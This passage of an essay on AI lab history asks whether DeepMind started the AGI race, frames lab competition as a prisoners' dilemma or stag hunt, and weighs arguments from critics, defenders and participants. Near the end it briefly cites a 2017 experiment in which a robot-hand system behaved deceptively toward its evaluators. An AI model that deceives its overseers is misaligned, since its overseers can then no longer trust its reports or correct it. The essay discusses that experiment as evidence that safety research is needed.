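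The ChatGPT explanation partly overlaps with the DeepMind one, because OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, began partly as an answer to DeepMind. Anthropic, the company in the false rumour, was founded by people who had left OpenAI. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, and some company would probably have turned one into a popular chatbot eventually.

Competition with China was not among the reasons Altman and Musk gave each other in May and June 2015, but it came up later. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

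DeepMind may also have had some influence on China. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017, two months before China published its national AI development plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The plan must have been in preparation before the Wuzhen match, but AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol more than a year earlier could have influenced it.

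DeepMind gave OpenAI's founders a rival to beat, but it didn't create the competition for AI talent or make language models profitable. Saying that DeepMind started the race is therefore too strong, though without it the race would probably have begun later and somewhat differently.

### Whether a race was inevitable

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race would have happened whatever anyone did. Hassabis hoped for a single laboratory, but that required the most ambitious people in technology to let one of them lead, and at least two of them would not. Mallaby's book also suggests that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to calm the race inside the United States. The LessWrong reviewer isn't sure whether Mallaby was making this claim himself or passing it on from Hassabis.

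The reviewer disagrees that competition with China justifies the race. Nuclear non-proliferation treaties show that countries can cooperate even when they are more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. Much of the book's evidence also suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer suspects that people use China to justify a competition they want anyway.

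The comparison with nuclear weapons only partly supports the reviewer. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads each. The treaty helped limit how many countries joined the arms race, but it didn't prevent the race. A nuclear test is also easier to detect than an improvement in a computer program, though the enormous data centres used to train today's AI systems are hard to hide.

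The argument about timing is stronger. In 2015 all the main competitors were part of American companies or were about to start one, so the American government could have restrained them without a treaty. But it didn't want to, because hardly anyone in government took AGI seriously.

Some race was probably inevitable once it became clear that AGI might be possible and very profitable, but the one that began in 2015 was much less inevitable. If Google had accepted outside oversight of DeepMind, or Musk had trusted Hassabis a little more, it might have started several years later and with fewer competitors.

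### How a race affects safety

Hassabis said at Stanford that AI companies are in a "prisoners' dilemma". Taking longer to make a system safe is harder than releasing it, so anyone who defects gains an advantage. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Two laboratories each choose between testing a new system for a year and releasing it immediately, and each number is how well the first laboratory does.

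| First laboratory's choice | The other one tests | The other one releases |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a year | 3 | 0 |
| Release now | 4 | 1 |

Each laboratory does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. So both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

But Hassabis also said that nobody wants a catastrophe. If an untested system might harm its own makers, releasing first is worth less to them. If that payoff falls from 4 to 2, a laboratory that expects its rival to test will prefer to test as well, because 3 is more than 2, but one that expects its rival to release will still release. Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, and its players can cooperate without anyone forcing them to, as long as they trust each other.

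The game the companies are playing depends on how much danger they think they are in. People who believe that AGI might kill everyone should be in the second game, which ought to make them easier to restrain. But they also need to trust their rivals, and OpenAI's founders were wondering whether Hassabis was evil. Each new company makes trust harder, since any one of them can break the agreement. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In a charter published that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, but it would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

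### The critics' case

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought nothing else the people involved had done with their lives mattered by comparison. He complained that developers had been starting to cooperate on safety and that Musk had destroyed that cooperation.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, pointed out that if OpenAI was that harmful, even a small part in making AI risk popular might outweigh all the good the AI safety movement had done. The reader quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Berger had mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's suspicion that one of the movement's biggest effects was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen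 was right, but he had not seen many people grapple with the possibility.

Yudkowsky's judgement assumes that the cooperation would have lasted. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter on safety had made no agreement that could have survived something as profitable as ChatGPT. With more time, the cooperation might have led to such an agreement, and OpenAI's founding certainly didn't help.

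A 2025 LessWrong post extended the argument to Anthropic. Its author called Dario Amodei and the researchers around him "moderate accelerationists", people who had sped up AI while sincerely worrying about it. At OpenAI they had quickly scaled up the GPT language models and published scaling laws that others could follow. In 2021 they left and founded a company that was supposed to put safety first but ended up competing to build the most capable models. The author thought that each of these acts had brought AGI so much nearer that nothing they did later could make up for it.

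An early Anthropic employee replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, and said they would have quit years ago if they had thought the company was doing more harm than good. The author gave almost no weight to safety research, partly because they believed nobody could keep an AGI under control for long enough, whatever the research found. Anyone who believes that should oppose every AGI company, however careful. The post is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the research might succeed.

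The post is relevant to DeepMind's story because the founders of later AI companies reasoned the same way. Altman thought somebody other than Google should build AGI first. Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI. Each new company had plausible reasons to distrust the one before it, but it also gave the existing companies another rival to worry about.

### The defenders' case

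Defenders of the community argue that AGI was coming anyway, and that worried people made its developers more careful. One LessWrong commenter wrote that ten years earlier they had expected AGI to come from finance or "blind mercenary orgs" such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. The commenter thought it far better that DeepMind and OpenAI had taken the lead, and credited Yudkowsky for this.

One of DeepMind's founders had written about the dangers of superintelligence, and the company employed safety researchers early on. But DeepMind took the lead as part of Google, and OpenAI did so with Microsoft's money. The careful founders also had to stay in charge for their caution to matter. Mustafa Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift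 of power from London to California. Huxiu relays an industry rumour that Hassabis had planned to leave altogether and that Google persuaded him to stay because it feared for its share price.

Another commenter made the same case more generally, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less. In the commenter's view, the resulting delay is a smaller effect and doesn't make up for this. The argument is reasonable for ordinary engineers, whom a company can replace fairly easily. It is weaker for people who start companies or discover how to make models much better, because their absence might delay progress by years. It also assumes that worried employees can change what their company does, but Google's staff could not stop its contract with the Pentagon.

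Some people go further and welcome the speed itself. They argue that progress in AI depends on both ideas and computing power. If researchers had put off large models while chips kept improving, they might later have made a sudden leap that gave society no time to adjust. In their view, releasing GPT-3 and GPT-4 early made the change more gradual. But the AI boom paid for many of the chips, which weakens this argument. Alphabet would not be spending nearly $200 billion a year if chatbots had remained a curiosity.

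Defenders also say that nobody can warn people about AGI without telling them it might be possible. This seems right, and Legg identified this problem in 2011. But the community had some choice about whom it told and how. It used the Singularity Summit to bring AGI researchers together with rich investors, when it could have spent the same effort on scientific societies or governments. In 2010 those audiences might not have listened. The AAAI's panel of experts had recently dismissed the idea, while Thiel and Tallinn were willing to pay for research on the problem.

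The remaining defence is that safety researchers needed real systems to work on. This is a version of Legg's reason for building first, and the 2017 experiment with the deceptive robot hand supports it. However, a university could have run that experiment, and safety research did not require several companies competing to build AGI as quickly as possible.

The defenders are probably right that there would have been AGI companies even without DeepMind and OpenAI. But they have to show that the extra care outweighed the lost time and destroyed trust, and so far the race has fairly steadily reduced that care. The race may have done little harm if AI turns out to be easy to control, but the lost years could matter a great deal if it doesn't.

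### What the participants say now

Jaan Tallinn has come closest to accepting the criticism. In replies to the 2025 post, he wrote that people often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him. He considered the question fair under functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Worried investors might make a difference if they all refused to invest, even though one refusal may change nothing.

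He still defended his policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders can easily raise money elsewhere, and that his investments return the most when AI advances quickly, which is when his donations are most needed. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to fund Anthropic, but he admitted he did not know whether the safety work he had supported made up for the AI development.

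Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic. He said he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, become biased in its favour, or take part in something he thought would raise the risk.

Tallinn's argument that his money was replaceable fits Anthropic better than DeepMind. In 2021 investors were eager to fund a team that had left OpenAI, whereas DeepMind struggled to raise what it needed in its last years of independence. Tallinn's own stake in DeepMind was small, however.

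Thiel now seems to regard Yudkowsky as a greater danger than AI. Altman thinks Yudkowsky sped AI up, but Thiel is afraid he will stop it. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, recordings of which were obtained by The Washington Post, Thiel described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. This is a big change from 2009, when he and Yudkowsky were on a panel together at the Summit, though Thiel had already said in 2007 that he wanted to accelerate.

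People on LessWrong sometimes claim that Yudkowsky has admitted to making things much worse by his own standards, by getting people interested in AI and helping bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence. When one commenter repeated this, another could only "vaguely remember" him saying something like it. In his 2021 remarks, Yudkowsky blamed OpenAI's founders, Musk above all, and did not admit fault for the introduction at Thiel's party.

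Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the technology had gone at least as well as he had imagined twenty years earlier, but that the environment was "far from" ideal. He said the competition was probably the most ferocious there has ever been, with companies racing each other and the United States racing China. He worried about a "race to the bottom" and wanted governments to step in urgently with rules flexible enough to keep up with a field that changes every week.

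He said that if he had been free to choose, he would have built AGI in a research institute like CERN, where the best scientists would criticise each other's ideas and test every step. AGI might then have arrived ten years later. People would not have had to wait for the benefits, because the institute could have turned parts of the work into specialised tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That delay is longer than the one most of the community's critics accuse it of causing.
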